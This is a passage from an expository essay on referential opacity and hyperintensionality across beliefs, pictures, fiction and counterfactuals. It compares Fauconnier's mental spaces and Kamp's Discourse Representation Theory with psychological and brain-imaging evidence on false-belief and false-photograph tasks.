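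Cresswell later raised a more general objection to propositions as fine-grained as these. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are different propositions but necessarily equivalent. "Not $p$" is usually defined as the proposition that is true exactly when $p$ is false, so "not $p$" and "not $q$" are the same proposition. Negating that proposition gives back both $p$ and $q$, so they must be the same too. To keep them distinct, we have to give up this simple account of "not". In his debate with Fine in *Hyperintensionality* (2026), Timothy Williamson adds that very fine-grained propositions lead to the Russell–Myhill paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox. Avoiding it requires restrictions that make the theory more complicated and less powerful.

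Nathan Salmon, Scott Soames and others reject the intuition that creates the puzzle. They hold that "Lois believes that Clark can fly" is true, because she believes a proposition about that man, and it is the same proposition whichever name we use for him. They argue that the report sounds false because it misleadingly suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Clark can fly", much as "John is sober today" is misleading if John never drinks.

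On this view Lois also believes that Clark *can't* fly, so she believes a proposition and its negation. To avoid calling her irrational, its defenders hold that contradictory beliefs are irrational only if the person holds them in the same way. Salmon calls these ways of believing "guises", and critics reply that guises are Frege's senses under another name. A further problem is that hearers normally have to be able to work out what a remark suggests from its literal meaning, yet it is hard to believe that ordinary speakers who deny that Lois thinks Clark can fly are at some level aware that what they are denying is literally true.

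### How good is the evidence for opacity?

Kripke questioned the step from what people say to what they believe. For example, we conclude that Lois does not believe that Clark can fly because she would reject the sentence "Clark can fly". This step relies on a principle Kripke calls disquotation, that people who sincerely accept a sentence they understand believe what it expresses. A stronger version adds that people who understand a sentence but don't accept it do not believe what it expresses.

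Kripke showed that disquotation causes trouble even if nobody swaps names. Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks no English, hears about London and accepts "Londres est jolie". By disquotation and translation, he believes that London is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours without translating it. He doesn't realise that his new city is the one he calls "Londres", and he accepts "London is not pretty". So Pierre seems to believe both that London is pretty and that it is not. Even if he is an excellent logician, he can't discover his mistake by logic alone, because he lacks information. If we apply the stronger principle, we contradict *ourselves*, since we must conclude from his French that he believes that London is pretty and from his English that he does not.

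The puzzle can arise with a single name, so refusing to translate "Londres" as "London" doesn't avoid it. Peter learns that someone called Paderewski was a famous pianist. Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Because he doubts that politicians can play, he assumes that this is someone else, though it is the same man. Peter accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when he thinks of the pianist and rejects it when he thinks of the politician. Theories that distinguish beliefs by the names in them can't explain the difference, because the name is the same in both cases.

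Translation can even yield an argument *for* swapping names. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and a translator would render both as "Germany". We could therefore translate a Hebrew belief report containing "Ashkenaz" into English, then back into Hebrew using "Germaniah". If translation preserves truth, we have swapped the names without changing the report's truth value. Kripke thought it "would be foolish to draw any conclusion, positive or negative" about whether names can be swapped in belief reports.

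Jennifer Saul raised a different doubt in 1997, using examples that contain no belief report. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out" can seem true even though "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Clark Kent came out" seems false. Pitt, in *A Return to Simple Sentences*, stresses that these sentences have none of the usual sources of opacity, such as attitude verbs, quotation or modal words. Diehl and Mount (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Opacity*, discuss a similar pair about the American judge John Roberts. Justice Roberts can issue writs of habeas corpus, but Chancellor Roberts, as he is known at the Smithsonian, apparently cannot.

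People have these intuitions even when they know that Clark is Superman. Braun and Saul (2002), in *Simple sentences, substitutions, and mistaken evaluations*, argue that the sentences in such pairs cannot differ in truth value, and that people make a mistake in evaluating them. This weakens the contrast between belief and time but does not remove it. "Yesterday Clark flew" may also sound wrong to someone picturing a man in a suit, but they can correct themselves by remembering that Clark is Superman. Remembering this doesn't make it seem any truer that Lois believes Clark can fly.

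### Desire, speech, pictures and stories

If belief reports are opaque, so are reports of many other attitudes. *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* remarks that it is not entirely clear how far the failure of substitution extends. Quine held that wishing and striving are opaque too, and expected the same of hope, fear and surprise. Lois, for example, may want to marry Superman without wanting to marry Clark. Kripke's puzzle also arises for desire. Pierre could want to visit the city he calls "Londres" while wanting to leave the one he calls "London". In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn argues that the puzzle is not specifically about belief or names.

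Substitution can fail in speech reports too. If Lois tells her editor "Clark is late again", it would be misleading, and many would say false, to report that she said Superman was late. Lois could be lying or reciting a script, so the failure does not depend on her believing what she says.

Whether pictures block substitution depends on how they get their content. Suppose a painter who thinks that Superman and Clark are two men paints them side by side, with Superman taller. In the painting, Superman is taller than Clark, but Superman is not taller than Superman. But a photograph of Superman in flight seems to be also a photograph of Clark in flight, because the camera recorded that man regardless of what anyone called him.

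A story can likewise treat one thing as two. The ancients gave the planet Venus separate names, Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. An author who took these for two planets could write a story in which Hesperus collides with Phosphorus, but it would not follow that Hesperus collides with Hesperus in the story. Fiction also seems to be hyperintensional. If a story can have someone square the circle, which is impossible, $2 + 3 = 6$ need not also be true in that story. Philosophers dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several who hold that only possible things can be true in a fiction, but Lewis, in a posthumously published letter, seems to have accepted that impossible fictions can differ from one another.

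### Counterfactuals and explanations

Replacing a name in a counterfactual with another name for the same person usually doesn't change whether the counterfactual is true. If the train would have crashed had Superman been ill, it would have crashed had Clark been ill. In *On the Substitution of Identicals in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Kocurek describes this as a widely held difference between counterfactuals and attitude reports. He notes that the only counterexamples in the literature come from counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals about something impossible. For instance, "If Ziggy Stardust weren't David Bowie, then Bowie wouldn't be Bowie" seems false, but becomes trivially true if we replace "Ziggy Stardust" with "Bowie". Kocurek argues that anyone who accepts that substitution can fail in counterpossibles should expect it to fail in some ordinary counterfactuals too.

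On the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible is true, because there are no possible worlds where the "if" part is true and the rest false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so could not have been fish. On these theories, "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is" are both true. Williamson has defended this result elsewhere. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, appeal to the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. If they are right, counterfactuals are hyperintensional, since all impossible suppositions are true at the same possible worlds, namely none.

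Another argument starts from possible suppositions, and Fine gives a version of it about permission. "Johnny has ice cream" is logically equivalent to "Johnny has ice cream, or he has ice cream and chocolate". If we can substitute one for the other, then telling Johnny that he may have ice cream amounts to telling him that he may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate. Permission to do one thing or another normally allows either, so Johnny concludes that he may have the chocolate.

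The same argument applies to counterfactuals. Suppose a certain match would have lit if I had struck it. By the swap, it would have lit if I had struck it or had struck it in a room without oxygen. If that implies that it would have lit in either case, then it would have lit in a room without oxygen. We have to give up either the swap or the inference from "if A or B" to "if B". In *A difficulty for the possible worlds analysis of counterfactuals*, Fine (2012) uses a puzzle about counterfactual reasoning to argue for giving up the swap, whereas a defender of Lewis or Stalnaker would give up the inference.

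"Because" seems to be hyperintensional as well. The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, but snow is not white because the proposition is true. Williamson thinks such judgements come from a rule of thumb by which we judge "A because B" by whether B would be a helpful answer to "Why A?" He argues that the rule must sometimes fail, because "furze" and "gorse" are synonyms for one prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, and "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false, although they mean the same. Fine replies that talking directly about the plant removes the problem with furze, but the asymmetry about truth remains. Whatever we call the proposition that it is raining, it is still true because it is raining.

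### Which boundary the arguments support

| Context | Swapping two names of one thing | Swapping necessarily equivalent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, necessity | safe | safe |
| Ordinary counterfactuals | usually seems safe | disputed |
| Counterpossibles | disputed | disputed |
| "Because" | usually seems safe | seems to fail |
| Belief, hope, desire | seems to fail | seems to fail |
| Fiction | seems to fail in some stories | fails if stories can be impossible |

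Hyperintensionality does not set mental contexts such as belief apart as a natural group, since "because" is hyperintensional too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that "Lois knows that" and "because" block different substitutions. Lois can know that Clark is in New York without knowing that Superman is, but whatever explains why Clark is there also explains why Superman is. Conversely, if Lois knows that Clark loves the Guggenheim Museum, she also knows that "Clark loves the Guggenheim Museum" is true. "Because" distinguishes these two claims, since Clark's loving the museum explains why the sentence is true but does not explain itself.

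The test with names gives a clearer boundary, but it puts desire, speech, paintings and stories on the same side as belief. The best-supported boundary is around representation in general, because all of these can represent one thing as two. A boundary around mental attitudes would be too narrow, even if paintings and stories block substitution only because of what their makers had in mind. For example, a shop's database could contain separate records for Clark Kent and Superman, compiled automatically from their purchases. According to the database, Clark might owe fifty dollars and Superman nothing, even if nobody had ever looked at either record.

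In the cup passages, opacity is therefore a reason to group belief with painting and to separate both from "yesterday", but not a reason to expect a mechanism used only for belief. The cup has only one name, so a model could keep Anna's colour apart from the real one without ever blocking a swap of names. Fauconnier grouped more of these contexts together, and explained opacity itself as a by-product of an operation that he thought beliefs, pictures, times and suppositions all share.

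## The view that all non-actual contexts are one operation

Fauconnier set out his theory in a book published in French in 1984 and in English, as *Mental Spaces*, in 1985. He proposed that people following a conversation build a network of small, temporary collections of information, which he called mental spaces. His later summary, also called *Mental Spaces*, gives the example of you climbing Mount Rainier in 2001. A speaker can report the climb as a past event, suppose it in a counterfactual, say that Max believes it happened, point to it in a picture or mention it as part of a novel. Fauconnier holds that all five sentences set up the same mental space and differ only in what the space is for.

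Fauconnier's term for context builders is "space builders". The chapter *Transspatial Operators, Philosophical Issues, and Future Perspectives* in the 1994 edition (Fauconnier, 1994) lists "believe" and "paint" together as verbs that set up new spaces, along with "prevent", "look for" and "wish".

### Building spaces step by step

Fauconnier works through a short story about Achilles chasing a tortoise. The hearer starts with a base space, which holds what the speaker presents as real. "Achilles sees a tortoise" puts two elements into it, $a$ for Achilles and $b$ for the tortoise, and records that $a$ sees $b$. Later sentences open four more spaces, each with its own counterpart of the tortoise:

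| Phrase | Space | What the space contains |
|---|---|---|
| "He thinks that the tortoise is slow" | Achilles' beliefs | the tortoise is slow |
| "he will catch it" | the future, according to those beliefs | Achilles catches the tortoise |
| "If the tortoise had been slow" | a counterfactual | the tortoise is slow and Achilles catches it |
| "Maybe the tortoise is really a hare" | a possibility | the animal is a hare |

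In between, "But it is fast" returns to the base space and adds that the tortoise is fast. This does not contradict Achilles' belief, because "slow" and "fast" are in different spaces.

Connectors link each element to its counterparts. In this story they express identity, since Achilles has beliefs about the same tortoise he is chasing. Counterparts need not resemble each other. For example, "When I was six, I weighed fifty pounds" links an adult to a much lighter child. Connectors can also link different kinds of things, such as a model and her image in a picture.

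A mental space, unlike a possible world, leaves most questions open. It contains what the conversation has put there and what it inherits from the space it was opened from. Suppose we have been discussing Romeo's hostility to Juliet, and someone says "Maybe Romeo is in love with Juliet." The new space inherits their names and other background, but not Romeo's dislike of her, which would contradict the new sentence. This default copying supplies unstated background, roughly as similarity to the actual world does in Lewis's theories of counterfactuals and fiction.

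### The Access Principle

Fauconnier (1985), in *Flowing of background information*, used mental spaces to explain why "The girl with blue eyes has green eyes" need not be a contradiction. If a painter gives a blue-eyed girl green eyes, "the girl with blue eyes" can describe the real girl, while "has green eyes" describes her counterpart in the painting.

The Access Principle, which the 1985 book calls the Identification Principle, generalizes this. If a connector $F$ links an element $a$ to an element $b$, so that $b = F(a)$, then a speaker can identify $b$ by naming, describing or pointing to $a$. The speaker can also identify $b$ directly, with a name or description that fits $b$ in its own space.

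These two routes can lead to different objects. Suppose a shelf holds two undamaged cups, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right. In a painting of the shelf, the colours are swapped and the left cup is chipped. Anna misremembers the shelf in the same two ways.

| | Base space | Painting | Anna's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | $a$: red, no chip | $a_P$: blue, chipped | $a_B$: blue, chipped |
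| Right cup | $b$: blue, no chip | $b_P$: red, no chip | $b_B$: red, no chip |

"In the painting, the red cup has a chip" and "Anna believes the red cup has a chip" each have two readings, depending on where we look for the red cup. If we look in the base space, we find $a$, and the connectors lead to $a_P$ and $a_B$, which both have a chip, so both sentences are true. If we look inside the painting or Anna's beliefs, we find $b_P$ or $b_B$, neither of which has a chip, so both sentences are false. The first reading is called transparent, or de re, and the second opaque, or de dicto.

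In Fauconnier's example, someone has introduced the spy James Bond to Ursula as Earl Grey, a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. We can say that Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome, or that she thinks the wealthy tea importer is. Both report the same belief, but Ursula would accept only the second description. Fauconnier concludes that opacity arises wherever a description can pick out its object in more than one way, and that it doesn't come from the meaning of "think" or the nature of belief. He says the same ambiguities appear with time, films and counterfactuals.

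This works well for descriptions, but the philosophical case for treating belief as special depends on names. To represent Lois Lane's beliefs, we need one man with two names in the base space and two men in her belief space, only one of whom can fly. "Lois believes that Clark can fly" is false if we look for Clark in her belief space, but true if we start from the real man and follow a connector to the Superman she believes in. Since a connector is a function and gives each element only one counterpart, we need two connectors, and the principle does not determine which one a speaker is using.

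The same treatment works for a painting of Superman standing next to Clark. But even if the Access Principle applies everywhere, some contexts can still represent one thing as two, while others, such as "yesterday", cannot.

Fauconnier also finds that presuppositions behave similarly in pictures and beliefs. In an interview, *Semantics and Cognition* (Fauconnier, Leitão de Almeida and Lisboa Júnior, 2020), he imagines a picture of Luke, a chain-smoker, with rosy cheeks and no cigarette. Someone remarks, "in that picture Luke has stopped smoking." "Stopped" presupposes that Luke used to smoke, which is true in reality but not in the picture. Similarly, a speaker who knows that Lucy used to be beautiful can say "According to George, Lucy is no longer beautiful" even if George doesn't know that she ever was.

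Sign languages provide further evidence. Users of American Sign Language refer to a person by pointing to a location they have assigned to that person in the space in front of them. Fauconnier cites Karen van Hoek's finding that a signer talking about someone in the past can point either to the location for the past or to the location for that person's counterpart in the present. The choice of location shows which route the signer took to refer to that person.

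He accepts that contexts differ in meaning, and counts at least nine readings of "The president must be very honest". "Must" can express an obligation, a conclusion or a requirement on a story someone is making up, and in each case the sentence can be about the present office-holder, whoever holds the office, or an unknown person who happens to hold it. The arrangement of spaces is the same for all three kinds of "must", and hearers tell them apart using separate knowledge about obligation, reasoning and storytelling.

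### Objections from formal semantics

Most formal semanticists want a compositional theory, in which the meanings of the words and the grammar that combines them determine the meaning of a sentence. Hintikka's clause fits into such a theory, but mental-space theory has no equivalent. The 2011 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) calls mental-space theory's procedure for building spaces informal and notes that it has no model-theoretic interpretation, meaning no definition of when a space is true of a situation. We can draw Anna's belief space with a blue cup in it, but the drawing does not specify what has to be true of Anna for the report to be correct.

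Fauconnier replies that a sentence out of context may not have truth conditions. *Meaning construction and mental spaces* (Evans and Green, 2006) discusses a childminder who tells an unruly boy, "If I were your father I would smack you." She may mean that his father is too lenient, that the boy is lucky not to be with his strict father, or that her job forbids her to smack him. The grammar is the same in each reading, but different features of the childminder and the father carry over into the counterfactual space. Fauconnier finds three readings in a similar sentence, and nine if Kirk Douglas says it to Jane Fonda while they are making a film, because the film adds spaces.

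For Fauconnier, truth conditions are therefore "the end point of this elaborate mental construction". Formal semanticists can accept much of this, since their clause for counterfactuals already lets the conversation determine which worlds count as closest. But Fauconnier gives no general rule for when an interpretation is true once the hearer has settled on it.

Another objection is that mental spaces put too few constraints on what follows from what. Hintikka's clause makes definite predictions about what else Anna believes, even if some are wrong. Default copying is much less definite. If a speaker has said that the cup has no chip, this fact is copied into Anna's belief space unless something contradicts it, although she may never have looked at the rim. A defender can reply that hearers do make such assumptions until they learn otherwise. That may be right, but what hearers assume about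 Anna differs from what follows from the report.

The theory does include specific rules, such as one for presuppositions. "Luke believes that Mary wants the king of France to visit" presupposes that France has a king. Fauconnier has this presupposition "float" from Mary's wishes to Luke's beliefs and then to the base space. If the conversation has established that Luke doesn't think there is a king, the presupposition stays in Mary's wishes. If it has established only that there is no king in reality, the presupposition reaches Luke's beliefs but goes no further. Fauconnier argues that this rule handles cases that earlier theories of presupposition got wrong.

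The psychologist Raymond Gibbs questioned whether blending theory, a later extension of mental spaces, makes testable predictions. In the interview, Fauconnier answers that a theory can, without any experiment, make predictions about data nobody has collected yet. Saussure, for example, inferred that the ancestor of the Indo-European languages had certain lost sounds, and Hittite tablets discovered later confirmed it. But Saussure's prediction could easily have failed, and a theory is harder to refute if it makes the number of readings a sentence has depend on which spaces the hearer has available.

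### Discourse Representation Theory

Hans Kamp's Discourse Representation Theory, introduced in 1981, also describes what a hearer builds as a conversation proceeds, but it includes exact truth conditions. An example from *Discourse Representation Theory*, by Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle, shows why Kamp thought truth conditions were not enough. "A delegate arrived" and "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive" are true in the same circumstances, but "She registered" can follow only the first. Kamp's explanation is that the first sentence adds a delegate to the hearer's representation, and "she" can then refer to her.

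The representation for "A farmer chased a donkey" is

$$[x, y : \text{farmer}(x),\ \text{donkey}(y),\ \text{chased}(x, y)]$$

The letters before the colon stand for the things under discussion, and the rest describes them. The representation is true if we can match $x$ and $y$ with a farmer and a donkey he chased. "Pedro doesn't have a donkey" has a second representation inside the first:

$$[x : \text{Pedro}(x),\ \neg[y : \text{donkey}(y),\ \text{owns}(x, y)]]$$

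This is true if we can match $x$ with Pedro but cannot then match $y$ with a donkey he owns. Since $y$ exists only inside the inner brackets, "it" cannot refer to the donkey if the next sentence is "It is grey". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this restriction follows from the truth conditions and needs no separate rule.

In 1990 Kamp argued that beliefs, too, must involve structured representations, because sets of worlds make people logically omniscient. In the resulting theory, a person's state of mind contains several representations, each with a label for its role. Suppose someone is holding a cup, believes it contains coffee and wants the coffee to be warm still:

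$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ANCHOR} &: [x : \text{cup}(x),\ \text{hold}(i, x)]\\
\text{BELIEF} &: [y : \text{contains}(x, y),\ \text{coffee}(y)]\\
\text{DESIRE} &: [\ : \text{warm}(y)]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $i$ is the person. The first line describes how she picks out the cup, and a separate link connects $x$ to the cup in her hand, much as Fauconnier's connectors link an element of a belief space to a real object.

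The desire is about $y$, the coffee, which the belief introduced. "Anna believes there is coffee in the cup and hopes it is warm" is natural, but the opposite order, "Anna hopes there is coffee in the cup and believes it is warm", is odd. Desires can build on beliefs, but the reverse is unusual, and the Access Principle does not predict this difference.

Kamp's theory therefore supports unification only in part. It handles negation, conditionals, belief and desire by placing representations inside other representations, and Kamp and others have applied the version for attitudes to fictional characters. But each kind of embedding needs its own rule. For a conditional, every way of matching the "if" part must extend to the "then" part. For attitudes, Kamp and colleagues extend the theory with additional syntax and semantics.

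The theory also treats the past differently from belief. In "Yesterday, Pedro tried to kiss Juanita. She slapped him", the past tense of "slapped" refers back to the attempted kiss much as "she" refers back to Juanita. That attempt is one more thing under discussion, so the past needs no inner representation of its own.

### Meaning and processing

Hamm, Kamp and van Lambalgen (2006) state their position in their paper's title, *There is no opposition between Formal and Cognitive Semantics*. *Representing events and discourse*, a comment on the paper, relates the divide between the two to Ray Jackendoff's distinction between a semantics that connects language to a reality independent of speakers and one that concerns mental representations. Formal methods can be used for both kinds. *Is semantics computational?*, another comment, agrees that the two traditions' insights are compatible but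 warns that a single theory that does justice to both will be very difficult to develop.

A theory of truth conditions and a theory of processing can both be right because they explain different things. Arithmetic determines that 7 × 8 is 56, but one calculator can reach that answer by repeated addition and another by looking it up in a stored table. Similarly, the truth conditions of sentences about beliefs and paintings do not determine how a language model processes those sentences.

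Steele and colleagues claim to have found a mechanistic version of Fauconnier's unification in language models, but say this does not settle the semantics of English. On their project page they are less careful, and contrast Fauconnier's unification with "the semanticist's separation". But the prediction that processing is separate comes from psychologists and neuroscientists who study how people understand other minds, not from semanticists who write separate clauses.

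## The view that people have separate machinery for beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what people believe, want and intend "theory of mind". The main evidence that people have separate machinery for it comes from comparing how they reason about false beliefs and about other things that no longer match the world, usually photographs.

### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard. The task uses a false belief because, if Maxi's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the chocolate, without thinking about Maxi's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made this point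 in 1978.

Perner, Leekam and colleagues report in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion* that 15% of three-year-olds and 76% of four-year-olds passed. Most three-year-olds who fail such tasks consistently choose the place where the object really is, so they are not guessing. They make the same mistake about their own earlier beliefs. In a later version, children saw a sweet box, said that it contained sweets, and then found a pencil inside. When the experimenter asked what they had thought was in the box before opening it, they said a pencil.

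However, three-year-olds can use a belief they are told about to predict what someone will do. Wellman and Bartsch (1988) asked children to guess whether Sam's puppy was in the garage or under the porch, and then told them that Sam thought it was in the other place. Three-year-olds correctly predicted where Sam would look 84% of the time. They never learned where the puppy was, so Sam's belief did not contradict a fact they knew.

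In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave a similar task to autistic children. A doll called Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. About 85% of typically developing children and 86% of children with Down's syndrome passed, but only 20% of the autistic children did. The autistic children averaged about 12 years old and had better verbal skills than the children with Down's syndrome, so general intellectual delay could not easily explain the difference.

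### A photograph in place of a mind

To pass the false-belief task, a child has to follow a story, remember two locations and resist giving the more obvious one, so a child who understands minds could still fail. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) kept the structure of the story but replaced the believer with a Polaroid camera. She published the experiments in 1990 under the name Zaitchik, and psychologists call her version the false-photograph task.

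Each child first took a picture and watched it develop. Then one puppet put a rubber duck on a bed and photographed it, and another puppet moved the duck to the bathtub. The experimenter held the photograph facing away from the child and asked, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" Three-year-olds answered correctly 46% of the time, compared with 54% on the false-belief task. Four-year-olds scored 67% on the photograph task and 89% on the false-belief task.

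Children therefore found photographs no easier than beliefs. This is a problem for theories in which young children fail belief tasks because they misunderstand how minds work, since a camera has no mind. Poor memory does not explain the result either. In another experiment, 26 of 27 four-year-olds correctly said where the object was when the puppet took the picture, but those 26 scored only 72% on what the picture showed.

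To test whether the children simply had too many events to track, Zaitchik-Samet built a sloping tube with a removable rod near the top. The child put in one toy and pulled out the rod, so that the toy slid to the bottom, then replaced the rod and put in a second toy, which stayed at the top. Like the camera, the tube acted on only one of the two objects, but it did not produce a representation. Three-year-olds located the toys correctly 70% of the time, and older children always did. On photographs, the same three-year-olds scored 25% and the older children 63%, although guessing was more likely to succeed there.

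These results suggest that young children have trouble with representations in general, including beliefs. But Leslie and Thaiss (1992; abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*) found that autistic children did very poorly on belief tasks and performed at or near ceiling on comparable tasks with pictures. A Macmillan textbook's summary of the same data shows that typically developing four-year-olds did better on beliefs than on pictures. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* similarly reports that autistic participants matched a comparison group with intellectual disabilities on tasks with photographs and scale models but did worse on false beliefs.

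### Leslie's theory-of-mind mechanism

Alan Leslie explains this pattern with a dedicated processor, the theory-of-mind mechanism, which he thinks works abnormally in autism. In the version Leslie (2000) describes, the mechanism builds representations with four parts. Suppose a child sees her mother pretend that a banana is a telephone. The child represents an agent (her mother), an attitude (pretending), an anchor (the banana) and a content ("it is a telephone"). Replacing "pretending" with "believing" gives a representation of a false belief. The anchor connects the attitude to a real object, much as Fauconnier's connectors do, while the content stays separate from what the child thinks about bananas.

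Typical three-year-olds seem to be a problem for this theory, because they have trouble with photographs as well as beliefs. Leslie and Thaiss answered that the false-belief task also requires a general selection process, which must suppress the assumption that a belief matches reality. This process is immature in three-year-olds, so they fail both tasks. Autistic children can select the right content for a photograph, but they lack a properly working mechanism to supply the content of a belief.

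The argument works only if autistic children fail false-belief tasks because of a problem with beliefs in particular. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* lists other groups who fail these tasks, including children with specific language impairment, cerebral palsy and, contrary to the 1985 result, Down's syndrome. This doesn't refute Leslie, because the difficulty could concern only minds even if other children have it too, a distinction made in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*. But if children with language impairments also fail, a language problem could explain some of the failures that Leslie attributes to his mechanism.

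### The temporoparietal junction

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used functional MRI to measure activity in the temporoparietal junction, the area on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of neurons. In their first experiment, 25 adults read short stories, some about false beliefs and others about hidden physical causes, such as a pot of water that is left on low heat and is empty by morning. In 22 of the adults, part of the junction responded more to the belief stories.

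Stories about physical causes are a weak control, because only the belief stories involve something that misrepresents the facts. The second experiment therefore used stories about false photographs. In one, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. Seven people took part in both experiments. In the region identified in the first experiment, the signal rose by 1.6% for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories.

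Saxe and Kanwisher also compared stories about what people wanted with physical descriptions of people and of objects. The region responded more to the stories about desires than to either kind of description. It responded no more to descriptions of people than to descriptions of objects, so the presence of a person was not enough to increase its response. The effects occurred on both sides of the brain, although later research has concentrated on the right. Sahin and colleagues cite more recent evidence that activity patterns on the right carry information about what a person believes, whether the belief is true or false.

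### Outdated photographs and misleading signs

The photograph comparison has a flaw that affects the studies of children as well as the brain scans. A photograph of the duck on the bed correctly shows where the duck was when Bert took the picture, so it is out of date but not false. Maxi, however, has a false belief about where the chocolate is *now*. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* describes this as a difference in perspective. If Julia thinks an ice cream van is at the lake and we know it is at the town hall, we disagree with her about where the van is now. An old photograph of the van doesn't conflict with what we know, because it shows where the van was at an earlier time.

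Perner and colleagues tested whether the two tasks require the same ability. In one experiment, a doll changed her dress after either another doll had seen it or the child had photographed it. In a third task, the experimenter described the same camera as a machine that turned a piece of paper the same colour as a screen, so the coloured paper was not a picture of anything.

| Task | Three-year-olds correct | Four-year-olds correct |
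|---|---|---|
| What colour does Susan think the dress is? | 34% | 76% |
| What colour is the dress in the picture? | 37% | 56% |
| What colour is the paper? | 66% | 66% |

Children again found the belief and photograph tasks about equally hard, but most of those who failed a task failed only one. Of 66 children, 21 passed both tasks, 17 failed both, 16 passed only the belief task and 12 passed only the photograph task. The correlation between success on the two tasks was 0.15, and 0.12 in a second experiment, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. If a single ability determined success on both tasks, the correlation should have been much higher.

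Directing where children looked also helped them more on the photograph task than on the false-belief task. When the experimenter made them look at the back of the photograph while answering, their success rate rose from 35% to 67%. Making them look at the doll with the false belief raised it only from 28% to 33%. Perner and colleagues conclude that the photograph task is hard because children confuse the shirt in the picture with the one in front of them, and the phrase "in the photo" does not always make clear to them which one is meant.

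They found the same confusion with time. Children were right 74% of the time when asked what the experimenter had removed from a shirt, but only 57% when asked what was on it at an earlier moment, such as when the camera clicked. Children therefore have the same difficulty with pictures and the past, which is choosing the right situation. Beliefs add a second difficulty, because the child also has to understand that a belief can be about the present and still be false.

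A signpost has no mind, but it can misrepresent the present, as a belief can. Parkin (1993) showed children a sign pointing to the wrong location for an object. The children knew where the object really was, and were asked where the sign showed it to be. Younger children gave the real location, and performance correlated strongly with performance on false-belief tasks. Perner and colleagues infer that beliefs are hard because they can be false. If so, passing the photograph task but failing the belief task does not show a problem with minds in particular. In *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, Perner and Leekam say that researchers concluded autism involves such a problem because they assumed the two tasks have equivalent structures.

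### Working memory, attention and brain damage

Saxe and Kanwisher's participants took longer to answer questions about photographs (2.8 seconds) than about beliefs (2.6 seconds), which seemed to rule out the possibility that the junction responds to beliefs because they are harder. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) pointed out in *False belief vs. false photographs* that the difficulty of the photograph stories could instead explain the result. Activity in the right junction falls as people hold more in working memory, so if photograph stories demand more working memory, they could reduce activity there and make the response to beliefs look special by comparison.

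In one study, 15 adults read 24 belief stories and 24 photograph stories, most of them standard in brain-imaging studies. They took longer to read the photograph stories and to answer questions about them, and they made the most mistakes about what the photograph showed. Those were the only questions that people with better working memory answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.53.

This is a plausible alternative explanation, but Callejas and colleagues did not scan anyone, and a correlation from 15 people is imprecise. Their explanation also does not account for all of Saxe and Kanwisher's results. Stories about desires produced a stronger response than physical descriptions of people, although neither involved a photograph and the two did not obviously differ in memory load.

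Attention could also explain the overlap. Jason Mitchell notes that a similar region on the right side of the brain responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve other people. Other scans suggest that attention and theory of mind use neighbouring but distinct parts of the right temporoparietal junction. If so, measurements too coarse to separate the two parts could make them appear to overlap.

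Brain scans have the same limitation as linear probes. They can show that activity differs between beliefs and photographs, but not that people need the active region to reason about beliefs. Studies of patients with brain damage give more direct evidence. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* compared how 11 patients did on false beliefs and on an improved photograph task. Patients with a specific impairment on beliefs also had one on photographs, and those who could handle beliefs could handle photographs. This counts against a mechanism used only for beliefs, although a large lesion might damage two separate mechanisms at once.

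### The grammar of "thinks that"

The linguist Jill de Villiers proposed that children learn to reason about false beliefs partly by mastering a grammatical construction. In "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard", the words after "thinks" form a complement clause, a clause that serves as the object of a verb. The whole sentence can be true even if the complement clause is false. Under her hypothesis, children who have learned this can use the same structure to represent what Maxi believes.

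De Villiers and Jennie Pyers tested the construction with short stories. In a typical story, a man thought he had found his ring, but it was really a bottle cap, and the child was then asked what the man thought. The story had just stated the man's belief, as the cup passages state Anna's, so the child did not have to work it out. A 2002 study followed preschoolers for a year and found that success with these sentences predicted later success on false-belief tasks, but early success on false-belief tasks did not predict mastery of the sentences.

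Training studies partly support de Villiers's view that complement clauses help children understand false beliefs. Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) found that practice with these clauses improved German three-year-olds' performance on false-belief tasks, but so did conversations about deceptive objects that avoided them. German uses the same kind of clause after "want" as after "think", yet Perner and colleagues found in 2003 that German children understand "want that" well before "think that". The clause itself is therefore not what makes beliefs hard, though de Villiers can reply that only "think" introduces a clause that may be false.

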